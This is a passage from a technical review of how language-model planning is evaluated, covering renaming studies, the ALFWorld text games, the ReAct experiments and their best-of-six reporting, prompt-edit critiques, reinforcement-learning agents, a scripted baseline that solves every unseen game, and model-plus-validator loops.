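On the other reading, a good reasoner uses names because they carry useful information. The word *unstack* suggests what the action does and when it is possible. People benefit from such hints too. In the Wason selection task, a reasoning test, most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers but do much better when a rule of the same form is about the legal drinking age. Few would conclude from this that people can't reason. However, the renaming studies did not test people on the same tasks, so they don't show how much human performance would drop.

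Help from names can explain a moderate drop in score, but it is a poor explanation for GPT-4o going from 17 tasks to zero with neutral names, complete rules and feedback after every move. GPT-4o evidently had no method that worked from the rules alone. That explanation fits Gemini 3.1 Pro much better, since it kept 94% of its score. GPT-5 and R1 fall in between, and the results can't show whether they lost the extra tasks because they misunderstood the rules or because they made mistakes in longer reasoning.

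In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had models write a Python program to solve the tasks in each domain. The model has to understand the rules only once, and the program keeps track of the state. When the researchers replaced the names with symbols such as `p2` and `o1`, programs that estimate the distance to the goal improved noticeably in three of ten domains and got worse in two. Programs that choose actions directly improved in one and got worse in two, but still solved every task in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner. This suggests that understanding rules without meaningful names is often not the main obstacle, and that renaming hurts planning largely by making it harder to keep track of a long plan. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers kept the best of many generated programs, and some of the gains could be due to luck.

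## Interactive tests: ALFWorld and the ReAct experiments

Unlike the tests covered so far, ALFWorld's household text games show the player only part of the environment at a time. They date from 2020 and were meant to train household robots in text before moving them to a simulated house. Since 2022 researchers have used them mainly to test language models, largely because of the experiment that introduced ReAct. ReAct's well-known score of 71% is the best of six trials, which averaged 57%.

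### From a simulated house to a text game

ALFWorld builds on ALFRED, a collection of chores in a simulated house where the agent sees images and moves in small steps, such as turning left. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes each ALFRED scene in PDDL and builds a matching text game. The PDDL domain defines what each command does, Fast Downward keeps the state up to date, and templates turn the facts the agent can see into English. One text command, such as heating a mug with the microwave, stands for many small movements in the simulator.

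The games take place in 120 rooms, split equally between kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. There are six types of task:

| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | Put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | Examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | Put a clean knife in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
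| Heat and place | Put a hot mug on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | Put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | Put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| Total | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The seen test games reuse rooms from the training games, with the objects in other places, while the unseen games take place in new rooms. Studies of language models usually report the success rate on the 134 unseen games, so each game accounts for about 0.75 percentage points.

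### One episode, turn by turn

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) includes an episode in which the goal is to put a clean knife on a countertop. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, played the game with a prompt containing examples without written thoughts. The game began by listing 25 places in the kitchen but none of the objects in them.

| Step | Command | Reply |
|---|---|---|
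| 1 | go to countertop 1 | Lists a lettuce, a mug, a pepper shaker and a spoon |
| 2 | go to countertop 2 | Lists seven objects, including knife 1 |
| 3 | take knife 1 from countertop 2 | Confirms that the agent has the knife |
| 4 | go to countertop 1 | Lists the same four objects as before |
| 5 | clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 6 | go to countertop 3 | Lists 13 objects, including knife 2 |
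| 7 | take knife 2 from countertop 3 | Nothing happens. |
| 8 | go to countertop 2 | Lists the six remaining objects |
| 9 | take knife 1 from countertop 2 | Nothing happens. |

PaLM then kept repeating steps 4 to 9. Step 5 failed because the agent was not at the sink. Step 7 probably failed because the agent was already holding a knife, and step 9 because that knife was knife 1. The agent could have recovered at any point by going to the sink. But the game gives the same reply to every failed command, whereas AutoPlanBench's simulator reports which precondition was not met.

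When the examples in the prompt included thoughts, PaLM solved the same game in 16 commands. It first wrote that it had to find a knife, clean it and put it on a countertop, and listed places where a knife might be. It then visited 11 places before it found the knife, including six closed cabinets and drawers that it never opened. The version without thoughts had found the knife at its second stop. The thoughts helped after the search, when PaLM wrote that it had the knife and now needed to go to the sink.

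### How the games differ from the PDDL tests

In ALFWorld, unlike in PlanBench and AutoPlanBench, the agent has to search for objects and remember where it has already looked. It also has to work out the rules. The prompts in PlanBench and AutoPlanBench state every precondition, but the ReAct prompt shows only two solved games. For example, the model has to infer from those games, or know from general knowledge, that it must stand at the sink to clean something.

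An agent that knew where everything was would need only four commands to move an object or examine it under a lamp, six to clean, heat or cool an object and then move it, and eight to move two objects. The average across the training games is 5.8 commands. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports 21,031 expert actions from these games, or about the same number per game (5.9) if all 3,553 were used. Yao and colleagues mention that a game can have more than 50 places and take an expert more than 50 steps, so searching must take up most of the steps in the long games.

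Finally, objects are mostly where people would expect them. A lettuce is likely to be in the fridge, and a desk lamp on a desk or a shelf. The renaming experiments were designed to remove this kind of knowledge, but in ALFWorld the agent needs it. The subgoals also come in the same order in every task of a type, so the agent doesn't have to work out an order as it does in the Sussman anomaly. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent has household knowledge and can keep track of a few subgoals, but weak evidence that it can plan in the sense of the earlier tests.

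### BUTLER, the original agent

Shridhar and colleagues built an agent called BUTLER, which learns in the text games and then acts in the simulator. Its text part reads the goal and the observations and writes the next command word by word. In the simulator, an object detector turns each image into a sentence like those in the text games, and a controller turns each command into movements using a ready-made map of the room.

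Plain trial and error did not work for training the text part. The researchers estimated the chance of randomly writing a valid ten-token command at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so the agent almost never received a reward. Instead, they had it imitate a rule-based expert, which chose all the actions at first and gradually handed over to BUTLER. When a command failed with the message "Nothing happens", BUTLER tried up to five alternative wordings or commands. Without these retries, its success rate on the unseen text games fell from 37% to 22%.

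The table shows the results for a single agent trained on all six task types.

| Setting | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Text games | 40% | 35% |
| Simulator | 19% | 10% |
| Simulator, with perfect object detection and movement | 37% | 26% |
| Simulator, with goals worded by people | 8% | 3% |

Most of the drop in performance in the simulator came from errors in seeing and moving. Some of it remained even with perfect vision and movement, partly because the text games ignore physical limits, such as a pot being too big for the microwave.

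The study's main claim was that practice in text helps an agent in the simulator. With perfect detection and movement, an agent trained only on text solved 34% of the simulator tasks in unseen rooms, while one trained only in the simulator solved 23%. Training on text was also about seven times faster. In rooms seen during training, the simulator-trained agent solved more tasks, 34% against 27%. The evidence for the claim is moderate, because the 11-point lead in unseen rooms amounts to 15 tasks and the researchers reported each agent's peak score.

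The language-model studies described below use only the text games, so their scores don't measure whether a model could see an object or physically pick it up.

### The ReAct experiment

For each task type, Yao and colleagues picked three training games at random and wrote out solutions. They included occasional thoughts to split the goal into subgoals, note when one was finished, choose the next, or suggest where an object might be. The prompt for each game contained two of the three solutions for its task type. Counting both orders, this gives six prompts per task type, and each of the six trials used a different one.

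The comparison condition, called Act, used the same solutions without the thoughts. A third condition, ReAct-IM, imitated an earlier robotics method called Inner Monologue, and its thoughts could only repeat the goal and the current subgoal. PaLM played the 134 unseen games in every condition.

| Method | Average of six trials | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| Act (no thoughts) | not reported | 45% |
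| ReAct-IM (restricted thoughts) | 48% | 53% |
| ReAct | 57% | 71% |
| BUTLER | | 37% |

Thoughts clearly helped PaLM. ReAct's worst trial reached 48%, above the best Act trial, and ReAct beat Act with each of the six prompts. Its relative gain ranged from 33% to 90% and averaged 62%, which implies that Act averaged roughly 35%. The comparison is well controlled because both conditions used the same solved games. The Act prompt printed in the paper contains a thought, although it is captioned as having none. If the real prompts had the same error, it probably mattered little.

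The content of the thoughts also mattered. ReAct beat ReAct-IM by 18 points in a comparison of their best trials, but by only 9 points on average, and ReAct-IM did better on the cleaning tasks.

### Why the best of six trials is too high

Suppose that all six prompts were equally good and gave PaLM a 57% chance of winning each game. The six scores would still differ by luck, and the highest would usually be above 57%:

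```
standard deviation of one trial ≈ √(0.57 × 0.43 / 134) ≈ 0.043
expected best of six            ≈ 0.57 + 1.27 × 0.043  ≈ 0.62
```

The highest of six random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. So reporting the best trial would add about five points even if the choice of prompt made no difference.

The real scores ranged from 48% to 71%, a gap of 31 games, so some of the prompts probably were better than others. But 71% isn't a fair estimate, because Yao and colleagues identified the best prompt by running all six on the test games, and someone with a new set of games wouldn't know which prompt was best. The researchers could have chosen the prompt on the 140 seen games and then run it once on the unseen ones. The average of 57% is a better guide to what a ReAct prompt written in this way would achieve with PaLM.

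The published table also uses "best" in two ways. The overall figures, 71% for ReAct and 45% for Act, each come from a single trial, but the figures for each task type come from whichever trial was best on that type. Averaging the type figures, weighted by the number of games, gives 75% for ReAct and 63% for Act. This narrows the gap from 26 points to 12, because Act's results depended more on having the right prompt for each type.

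Yao and colleagues labeled the scores correctly and printed ReAct's average beside its best trial. Google Research's later blog summary, *ReAct* (2022), omits the label and gives 71, 45 and 37 as plain success rates.

The choice of prompt matters less with a stronger model. When *ReSpAct* (2024) repeated the six-prompt design with GPT-4o, ReAct's best trial scored 80.6% and its average was 79.4%.

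### Which BUTLER score ReAct beat

The abstract of the ReAct paper reports a lead of 34 points over earlier learning methods, which is 71 minus 37. The 37% comes from a table in the ALFWorld paper and belongs to the single BUTLER agent that had to learn all six task types. ReAct had an easier job, since its prompt always matched the type of the game. The closer comparison is with the six specialist agents that Shridhar and colleagues trained, one for each type. Their paper gives no overall score for these, but it can be worked out from the scores per type and the number of games:

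| BUTLER version | How the researchers chose among eight training runs | Unseen text games |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all types | Best score on the training games | 37% |
| Six specialists | Best score on the training games | 51% |
| Six specialists | Best score on the test games | 68% |

The last row has the same flaw as ReAct's best trials, so it is fairer to compare it with the 75% that ReAct reaches with the best prompt for each type. ReAct's average of 57% is best compared with the 51%. In both comparisons, the lead is six or seven points, or eight to ten games, which could easily be chance.

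ReAct matched the specialist agents using a total of 18 hand-written example solutions, while BUTLER learned from tens of thousands of practice episodes.

A much stronger baseline already existed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) trained GPT-2, a small language model with 345 million parameters, on the expert solutions to all 3,553 training games. They chose which version to test by its score on the seen games, and it solved an average of 95% of the unseen games over five training runs. Trained on only 42 expert solutions, it solved 40%, and 60% after further practice in the games. Yao and colleagues mention this work in a footnote but leave it out of their table because the model was trained on all task types, though so was the BUTLER agent behind the 37%. ReAct's 71% was never the highest score on ALFWorld, but it was remarkable for a model with no training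 on the games.

### How ALFWorld became a standard test

ReAct needed no training, and its prompts and code were public, so others could easily build on it. The 134 unseen ALFWorld games also became the household part of *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for language-model agents.

The best-known follow-up is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which lets an agent retry a game it has lost. The agent ran on GPT-3 with ReAct's examples. If it kept repeating a command with the same result, or took more than 30 actions, it wrote a short note about what had gone wrong. The game then started again with up to three such notes in the prompt. After 12 rounds, the agent had solved 130 of the 134 games, or 97%.

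This is a cumulative score, which counts a game as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it can't be compared with ReAct's 71%. The study's own baseline is a fair comparison because it also retried failed games, but without writing notes. It stopped improving after six or seven rounds and ended about 22 points lower. If its failures had been bad luck, more attempts would have fixed them. The plateau is good evidence that the failures were systematic and that the notes helped the agent overcome them.

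However, part of the gain probably came from learning about the particular room. A restart puts everything back where it was, so a note about which shelves were empty is still true in the next attempt. Shinn and colleagues count this among the main benefits of the agent's memory. A robot that fails in a real kitchen cannot reset it, and its notes would be less useful in a different kitchen.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the original result. PaLM was never publicly available. Yao and colleagues also ran PaLM's best prompts on GPT-3, which solved 78.4% of the games, but OpenAI shut that model down in January 2024, as Dutta and Hsiao (2024) point out in *Towards Autonomous Agents*. Dutta and Hsiao tried the ReAct prompts on eight small open models, with success rates from 8% to 62%. Each model had 12 hours and played between 29 and 103 games, so the ranking is only rough. As in the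 knife episode, failing models commonly tried to take an object that wasn't there and repeated the command until they ran out of steps.

Later studies often changed the rules. The code that Shridhar and colleagues released can supply a list of admissible actions, which BUTLER did not use and the ReAct prompts do not contain. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) gives its agent this list at every step and stops after 25 steps, half the limit that Dutta and Hsiao used. Some studies now report single and repeated attempts separately. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct scored 38.8% on the stricter measure and 48.5% on the more generous one. Both scores are far below GPT-3's from 2022, more likely because the set-ups differ than because ability has declined.

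The scores from 2020 to 2024 are all out of date. Trained agents complete about 90% of the games, and *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) shows that a script with a fixed search order can solve them too.

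## What an ALFWorld score measures: prompt changes, training and scripted policies

If a short script can solve ALFWorld, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plans well or even uses what it observes. Such doubts began with the question of whether the ReAct prompt worked because of its written thoughts.

### Changing the examples in the ReAct prompt

Kambhampati's group, which also built PlanBench, tested this directly. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, kept the original set-up, in which the prompt contains two solved games of the same type as the new one, and edited only those two games. The published version, by Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, adds the missing comparison with no thoughts at all. These were the main edits:

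- Thoughts at the start: all the thoughts in an example move into one block before the first action, and no longer name specific places.
- Placebo thoughts: each thought becomes a stock phrase about taking a deep breath and working step by step.
- Failures: the example includes two impossible actions, each followed by the game's reply "Nothing happens."
- Synonyms: the examples use different words for 36 objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", while the game keeps the original words.
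- Shortest route: the agent in the examples goes straight to the object, without searching.
- Another task type: one or both examples come from a different type of task.

The table gives the success rates in the published version. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 unseen games. GPT-4 and Claude were tested on only 60 of them, ten of each type, to save money.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
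|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts (Act) | 34.3% | 44% | 70% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| Thoughts at the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Failures | 43.3% | 47% | 60% | 53.3% |
| Synonyms | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10% | 50% |
| Shortest route | 20.1% | 39.5% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| One example of another type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 60% |
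| Both examples of another type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

Moving the thoughts to the start helped all three OpenAI models, so spreading them through the game can't be what makes ReAct work for those models. Claude did worse by four games out of 60, which could easily be chance.

Bhambri and colleagues go further and argue that the content of the thoughts hardly matters either, but the evidence for this is weaker. Thoughts helped GPT-3.5 Instruct and Claude, and both did worse when placebos replaced the real thoughts, with Claude solving 18 games instead of 34. The other two models did better without thoughts, so placebos unsurprisingly did them no harm. Three of the four models also did better with a single block of thoughts at the start than with no thoughts.

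GPT-4 is the exception, solving 42 games without thoughts and 16 with them, a gap far too large to be chance. It did clearly better with thoughts in AutoPlanBench, so the reversal is probably related to this prompt format.

In the study's strongest result, no model solved more than 7% of the games when both examples came from another task type. This may be partly because the ReAct prompt doesn't list the commands, so a model has to learn their wording from the examples. For cleaning games, the researchers used two cooling games as examples, which never show how to write the cleaning command.

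In another test, the examples showed how to move one object and the new game required moving two. The prompt contained all the necessary commands, and the model only had to do the same thing twice, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's score still fell from 52% to 9%. This is good evidence that the model was largely imitating the sequence of steps in the examples. It also means that ReAct's scores depended on a person choosing the right kind of example for each game, which is harder outside a benchmark with six task types.

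### One model, very different scores

The critique also has a weakness, because its baseline scores are unusually low. GPT-3.5 Instruct solved 50.7% of the games with the standard ReAct prompt, or 44.7% in the 2024 version. In *ReAct Meets ActRe*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) reran ReAct on the same model and got 83%. They reported the best of six prompts, but that can't fully explain a gap of more than 30 points.

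Scores for newer models differ more clearly from paper to paper. Bhambri and colleagues left GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B out of their ALFWorld table because both scored zero with every prompt. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports 23.1% for Llama 3.1 8B with a ReAct prompt laid out as a conversation, and 76.1% for the 70B version. GPT-4o averaged 79.4% with ReAct in the *ReSpAct* experiments, and 48% in a table that several papers on training agents reuse.

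GPT-4o has scored 0%, 48% and 79% on ALFWorld. Its ability to do the household tasks can't have varied that much, so the zeros more likely come from a failure to write commands in the exact form the game accepts. Verma and colleagues saw this with Claude 3 Haiku, which wrote no well-formed actions even after they added instructions about the format.

This doesn't invalidate the comparisons within the critique, since every prompt for a given model ran in the same set-up, but it does limit how far they generalise. Editing the examples may help or hurt mainly by changing how often a model gets the format right, and the scores don't separate that effect from better or worse decisions.

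### Training on the games

Training removes much of this dependence on the prompt, because the model learns the commands and task types from thousands of games. In 2021, Micheli and Fleuret showed that a small model trained to imitate expert solutions could solve nearly all the unseen games. Later work tried to train models without expert solutions.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the successful ReAct episodes from GPT-3.5's attempts at 600 of the 3,553 training games. The fine-tuned model solved 86% of the unseen test games. For each training game that the agent lost, they then tried random alternative actions and had a language model write a reason for each one afterwards. The episodes that succeeded became new training data, contrasted with the failed one. Two further rounds of this raised the score to 94% and then 96%. They also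 report 100%, but that is cumulative over the agents from all four rounds.

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays the training games itself and receives a reward only for finishing the task. In GRPO, a common method, the agent plays the same game several times, and each attempt gets credit according to how it compares with the others:

```
credit = (result of this attempt − average result) / standard deviation of the results
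```

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets a credit of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

The weakness of this rule is that it gives every action in an attempt the same credit. If an agent finds the mug, heats it, and then loops until it runs out of steps, training discourages the good actions along with the bad. GiGPO, a method from 2025, also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to similar situations, weighted by how closely their descriptions match.

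Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, instead start training near the end of a solved game and gradually move the starting point back to the beginning. The method requires solved games and an environment that can restart from the middle of a game.

The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Du and colleagues took the figures in the first four rows from earlier work.

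| Agent | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| Untrained, with ReAct | 12.8% | 31.2% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Fang and colleagues | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Du and colleagues | 90.1% | 96.1% |

Training clearly has a large effect. The ranking of the best methods is much less certain, because the last two rows differ by only 1.6 points at the larger size, or about two games. Du and colleagues report a margin of 1.4 points, but they got it by testing one trained model three times, and a second training run might differ by more.

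GiGPO's scores at the smaller size differ by nearly eight points. Its published score is 86.7%, Fang and colleagues report 85.2%, a retrained version scored 82.8% on unseen rooms, and a publicly released copy scored 79.1%. That spread is larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

### What training improves

The retrained version comes from *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which examined why trained agents still fail. The paper's GiGPO agent repeated an earlier action or observation in 45% of its steps. It would try the same impossible command until its steps ran out, or walk back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

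Their remedy is a small penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, each time the game returns text that the agent has already seen in that episode. With this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 94% of the games, repeated itself in 11.5% of its steps, and averaged 22 steps per game instead of 32.

A comparison by Dupty and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained two agents for 100 steps with identical settings, except that only one had the penalty. In unseen rooms, the penalised agent came across the target object in 86% of games and the other in 65%. After the penalised agent tried an impossible action, its next action was possible 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the other agent.

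Much of the progress on ALFWorld therefore seems to be in searching a room without repeating the same steps. This is useful, but simple programs can already do it, and it needs little of the look-ahead that Sokoban or the 8-puzzle requires.

### A program written in advance

Some recent agents solve every unseen game without training on ALFWorld. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek's Flash model write a program to play each game. If the program failed, the model could repair it up to five times. To study how much a second model call should be able to change while the program runs, they compared three levels of control.

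The agent solved all 134 unseen games both when no changes were allowed and when the reviewer could edit only the details of the next command. It solved 127 when the reviewer could replace the rest of the program. On 87 games from rooms that also appear in the training set, it solved slightly more when the reviewer could change more, with 85, 86 and 87 solved in the same three settings. These scores are high, but the limit of 100 actions was twice the usual one.

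In another run on the 87 games, the first program solved 79, before any repairs or reviewer changes. The model made all of its decisions when it wrote the program. The program could react to what it found, for instance by stopping its search when the object turned up, but only in ways the model had already written into it.

Ning and colleagues also point out that the 134 unseen games take place in only four rooms, whereas the 87 cover 52. An agent can therefore lose many games by misunderstanding one room, or win nearly all of them because its habits happen to suit the four. The number of independent tests is much smaller than 134, so the usual error margins for ALFWorld scores are too narrow.

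### A script that solves every unseen game

Chen and Chen went further and removed the language model. Their script, Patrol, counts how often each kind of object lies in each kind of place in the training games. In a new game, it visits places in order from most to least common for the target object, opens any that are closed, and checks only whether the object is there. Once it finds the object, it carries out a fixed sequence for the task type, such as take, clean and place.

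To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, Patrol goes to cabinets 6 and 5, finds the bowl at cabinet 4, and finishes in ten steps. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3%, even though it has access to facts about the room that a player can't see.

Patrol also solved 138 of the 140 seen games. In one of the two it lost, a ladle lay on the dining table, which the script ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, the missing CDs were on a desk that the game places in the same spot as the drawer where Patrol already stood. The command to go to the desk did nothing, so Patrol never looked there.

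A second version of the script ignored the description of the room and read only the list of admissible actions, which trained agents usually receive at every step. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the bowl is in cabinet 4, so the script could still locate the bowl. This version also solved all 134 games.

To confirm the source of the information, Chen and Chen added decoys, so that the list included taking the target object at every place. The script that read the list fell to 18.7%, while the one that read the descriptions still solved every task. An agent with the standard list could thus reach a perfect score without using the game's descriptions. The original ReAct prompts did not contain the list, so this leak can't explain ReAct's scores. The predictable placement of objects affects every agent, with or without the list.

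Patrol never checks whether its actions worked. In another test, each action on an object had a 30% chance of having no effect, and Patrol's success rate dropped to 33.6%, about what one would expect. Cleaning, heating or cooling an object takes three such actions (take it, treat it, put it down), and the chance that all three work is 0.7³, or 34%. Patrol solved 29% of the cleaning games, 39% of the heating games and 38% of the cooling games. With one extra rule, to repeat an action if the game returns "Nothing happens", its success rate rose back to 100% and it needed fewer than two extra steps per game.

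### What the trained agents respond to

A script can solve the games with little observation, but trained agents may not work the same way, so Chen and Chen ran six Qwen2.5 models through altered versions of the unseen games. They emptied every observation, added decoys to the list, did both, made actions fail silently as before, or added a true or false hint about where the object was. The table shows how many of the 134 games each agent solved.

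| Agent | Normal | No observations | Decoy list | Both | Silent failures | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 68 | 34 | 57 | 13 | 56 | 99 | 46 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 81 | 25 | 66 | 9 | 70 | 104 | 52 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 106 | 70 | 82 | 34 | 90 | 123 | 83 |
| 7B, untrained | 25 | 13 | 26 | 11 | 14 | 49 | 4 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 123 | 100 | 112 | 32 | 117 | 133 | 87 |

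The strongest agent, the 7B model trained with GiGPO, solved 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% without observations. It solved only 23.9% when the list of valid actions was also unreliable, so it evidently uses both sources of information and can manage with either one. When the researchers removed the list, every agent scored zero, partly because the list also supplies the exact names. The 7B agent, for example, tried to go to "coffee table 1", which the game calls "coffeetable 1".

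With a true hint, the strongest agent solved 133 of the 134 games, so nearly all of its failures without a hint come from not finding the object.

A false hint lowered the agent's score by 26.9 points, or 36 games. The agent went to the named place first in every game, which is reasonable, but one wasted visit should use only a step or two out of 50, and a sensible searcher would then continue as usual. The agent's prompt includes only its last two steps, so it may lose track of where it has already been once the hint has taken it off its normal route.

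#### Measuring the response to a single change

A whole game mixes many decisions together, so Chen and Chen also measured how an agent reacts to one edit at one moment. They collected 1,376 situations from games that the expert solved and edited each one so that a particular action became right or wrong. Their measure of responsiveness is

```
R = σ × [ P(A | edited input) − P(A | original input) ]
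```

Here A is the action that the edit makes right or wrong, and P is the probability that the agent chooses it, estimated from eight samples. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make the action more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. An agent that follows the edit perfectly has R = 1, and one that ignores it has R = 0.

If the agent has just picked up a mug and the researchers change the game's reply to "Nothing happens," the agent should try again, so A is taking the mug and σ is +1. If the agent chose A in none of eight samples before the edit and in two of eight after it, R would be 0.25. The strongest agent averaged 0.03 on edits of this kind, so the failure message changed about one answer in 33.

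Across all kinds of edit, this agent scored 0.50 when only the observation changed, 0.25 when only the list changed, and 0.69 when both did. The 1.5B model trained with GiGPO showed the opposite pattern, with 0.24 for the observation and 0.44 for the list. Two agents trained with the same method can therefore rely on different inputs, and this difference would not be visible in their success rates.

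The low score for reported failures fits the agent's behaviour in full games, where it repeated the failed action after only 13 of 403 silent failures. It still solved 87.3% of the games, because it usually detected the problem later, when the next action it needed was not on the list. This delay added an average of 7.4 steps per game. ALFWorld leaves room for such delays, but a program that deletes an original without checking the copy cannot recover it if the copy failed.

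### How far the audit goes

Chen and Chen acknowledge that the decoys and silent failures never occur in training, so an agent may fail these tests because they are unfamiliar, not because it can't use what it sees. They propose training a control agent on altered games to distinguish these explanations. This concern matters most for the low scores with decoys and empty observations combined. It matters less for the test in which the game reported a failure, because ordinary games give the same reply to impossible actions.

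They also note that each agent played each game once, using the prompt format it was trained on, and that agents trained without the list may behave differently. All six models are small by current standards, so the audit doesn't show how a frontier model would respond to the same edits. The silent-failure test would be the most informative one to repeat, since a strong reasoning model might well check its results without special training.

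Patrol's success depends on knowledge that people built into it. Chen and Chen wrote the sequence for each task type, and the search order comes from training games whose rooms resemble the test rooms. They expect a script like this to do worse where objects are less predictable. A person who understood the rules of ALFWorld could write such a script, whereas the untrained models had to work the rules out from the prompt. GPT-3's score of 78% in 2022 was therefore still evidence that it could turn two examples and general knowledge into mostly legal, relevant commands.

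### What to report beside the score

A high ALFWorld score is good evidence that an agent can write legal commands, recognise the object it needs and complete a short, fixed routine within the step limit. It is weak evidence that the agent can plan, and no evidence that it notices when an action fails.

Chen and Chen recommend that researchers publish a script's score next to the agent's for comparison, along with the agent's score when the interface changes. A trained agent that scores 96% beats the benchmark's own expert, which scores 90.3%, but does worse than a script that uses a table of where things are usually kept. Chen and Chen also advise against giving agents an input that repeats the state of the game, as the admissible-action list does.

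Another control, for an agent that relies on examples in its prompt, is to test it with examples from another task type, which shows how much it imitates them. A trained agent needs several training runs, because copies of GiGPO differ so much. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the agents had the same step limit, memory of earlier steps and number of allowed attempts.

None of this would make the games harder. The four test rooms would still be too few, and objects would still be where the training games suggest. Placing objects at random would take away the advantage of the frequency table, but it would also remove the test of common sense that ALFWorld was partly meant to provide. It might be better to keep the sensible placement and make the outcomes of actions unreliable, so that an agent has to check each result before choosing its next action.

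## Systems that pair a language model with a planner or a checker

A classical planner returns only valid plans but can't read English, while a language model can read English but writes some plans that are wrong. Researchers have therefore combined language models with planners and plan validators. The model can propose plans for a validator to check, translate an English task into PDDL for a planner to solve, or write code that helps a planner search.

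### The model proposes and a validator checks

Kambhampati's group calls its version of this arrangement LLM-Modulo. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, describe a loop:

1. The model reads the task and writes a plan.
2. VAL checks the plan against the PDDL files.
3. If the plan is valid, the system returns it. Otherwise, a program puts VAL's error messages into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

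Within 15 rounds, the loop between the language model and the validator solved 82% of a subset of the PlanBench Blocksworld tasks and 70% of the Logistics tasks. GPT-4 had solved about 34% of the full Blocksworld set in one attempt. The loop solved about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld tasks, because the validator can reject bad plans but the model still has to produce a correct one.

Extra attempts alone could produce a gain of this size. Suppose a model has a 34% chance of solving any task, and each attempt is independent of the last:

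```
solved within  4 attempts = 1 − 0.66^4   ≈ 0.81
solved within 15 attempts = 1 − 0.66^15  ≈ 0.998
```

Real attempts are not independent, and a model can fail the same task repeatedly, which is probably why the loop stopped well short of 99%. But the 82% is not evidence that the model learned from the error messages. *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by Kambhampati's group in which the gains came from repeated attempts under a reliable checker, and the content of the criticism mattered little.

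The loop has the advantage that its checks don't have to be written in PDDL. Kambhampati and colleagues also used it for travel planning, with small programs that checked the budget or the variety of the sights. The best earlier prompting method had solved 0.7% of these tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ten rounds of checking raised the success rate about sixfold. If that increase was measured from 0.7%, the loop still failed on roughly 96% of the tasks.

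### When the model checks its own work

Replacing the validator with a second call to GPT-4 worked badly in a graph-colouring experiment that Kambhampati and colleagues report. The task is to colour each point in a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. GPT-4 was poor at finding colourings and no better at judging them. When it criticised its own answers and tried again, it did worse than when the researchers took its first answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

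*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 build a tree of partial plans and judge each branch. The model ranked the branches sensibly but often couldn't tell whether a plan had reached the goal.

Later models still raise too many false alarms. *ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, gave PDDL actions to nine models from 2023 to 2025 and asked whether each action contained an error. Without worked examples, the models wrongly flagged 189 of 648 correct cases (29%) and missed 50 of 432 faulty ones (12%). They were worst at noticing omissions, such as a missing precondition. These questions concern the rules of a domain, not plans, but a checker that rejects 29% of correct answers would cause the same trouble as GPT-4 did in graph colouring.

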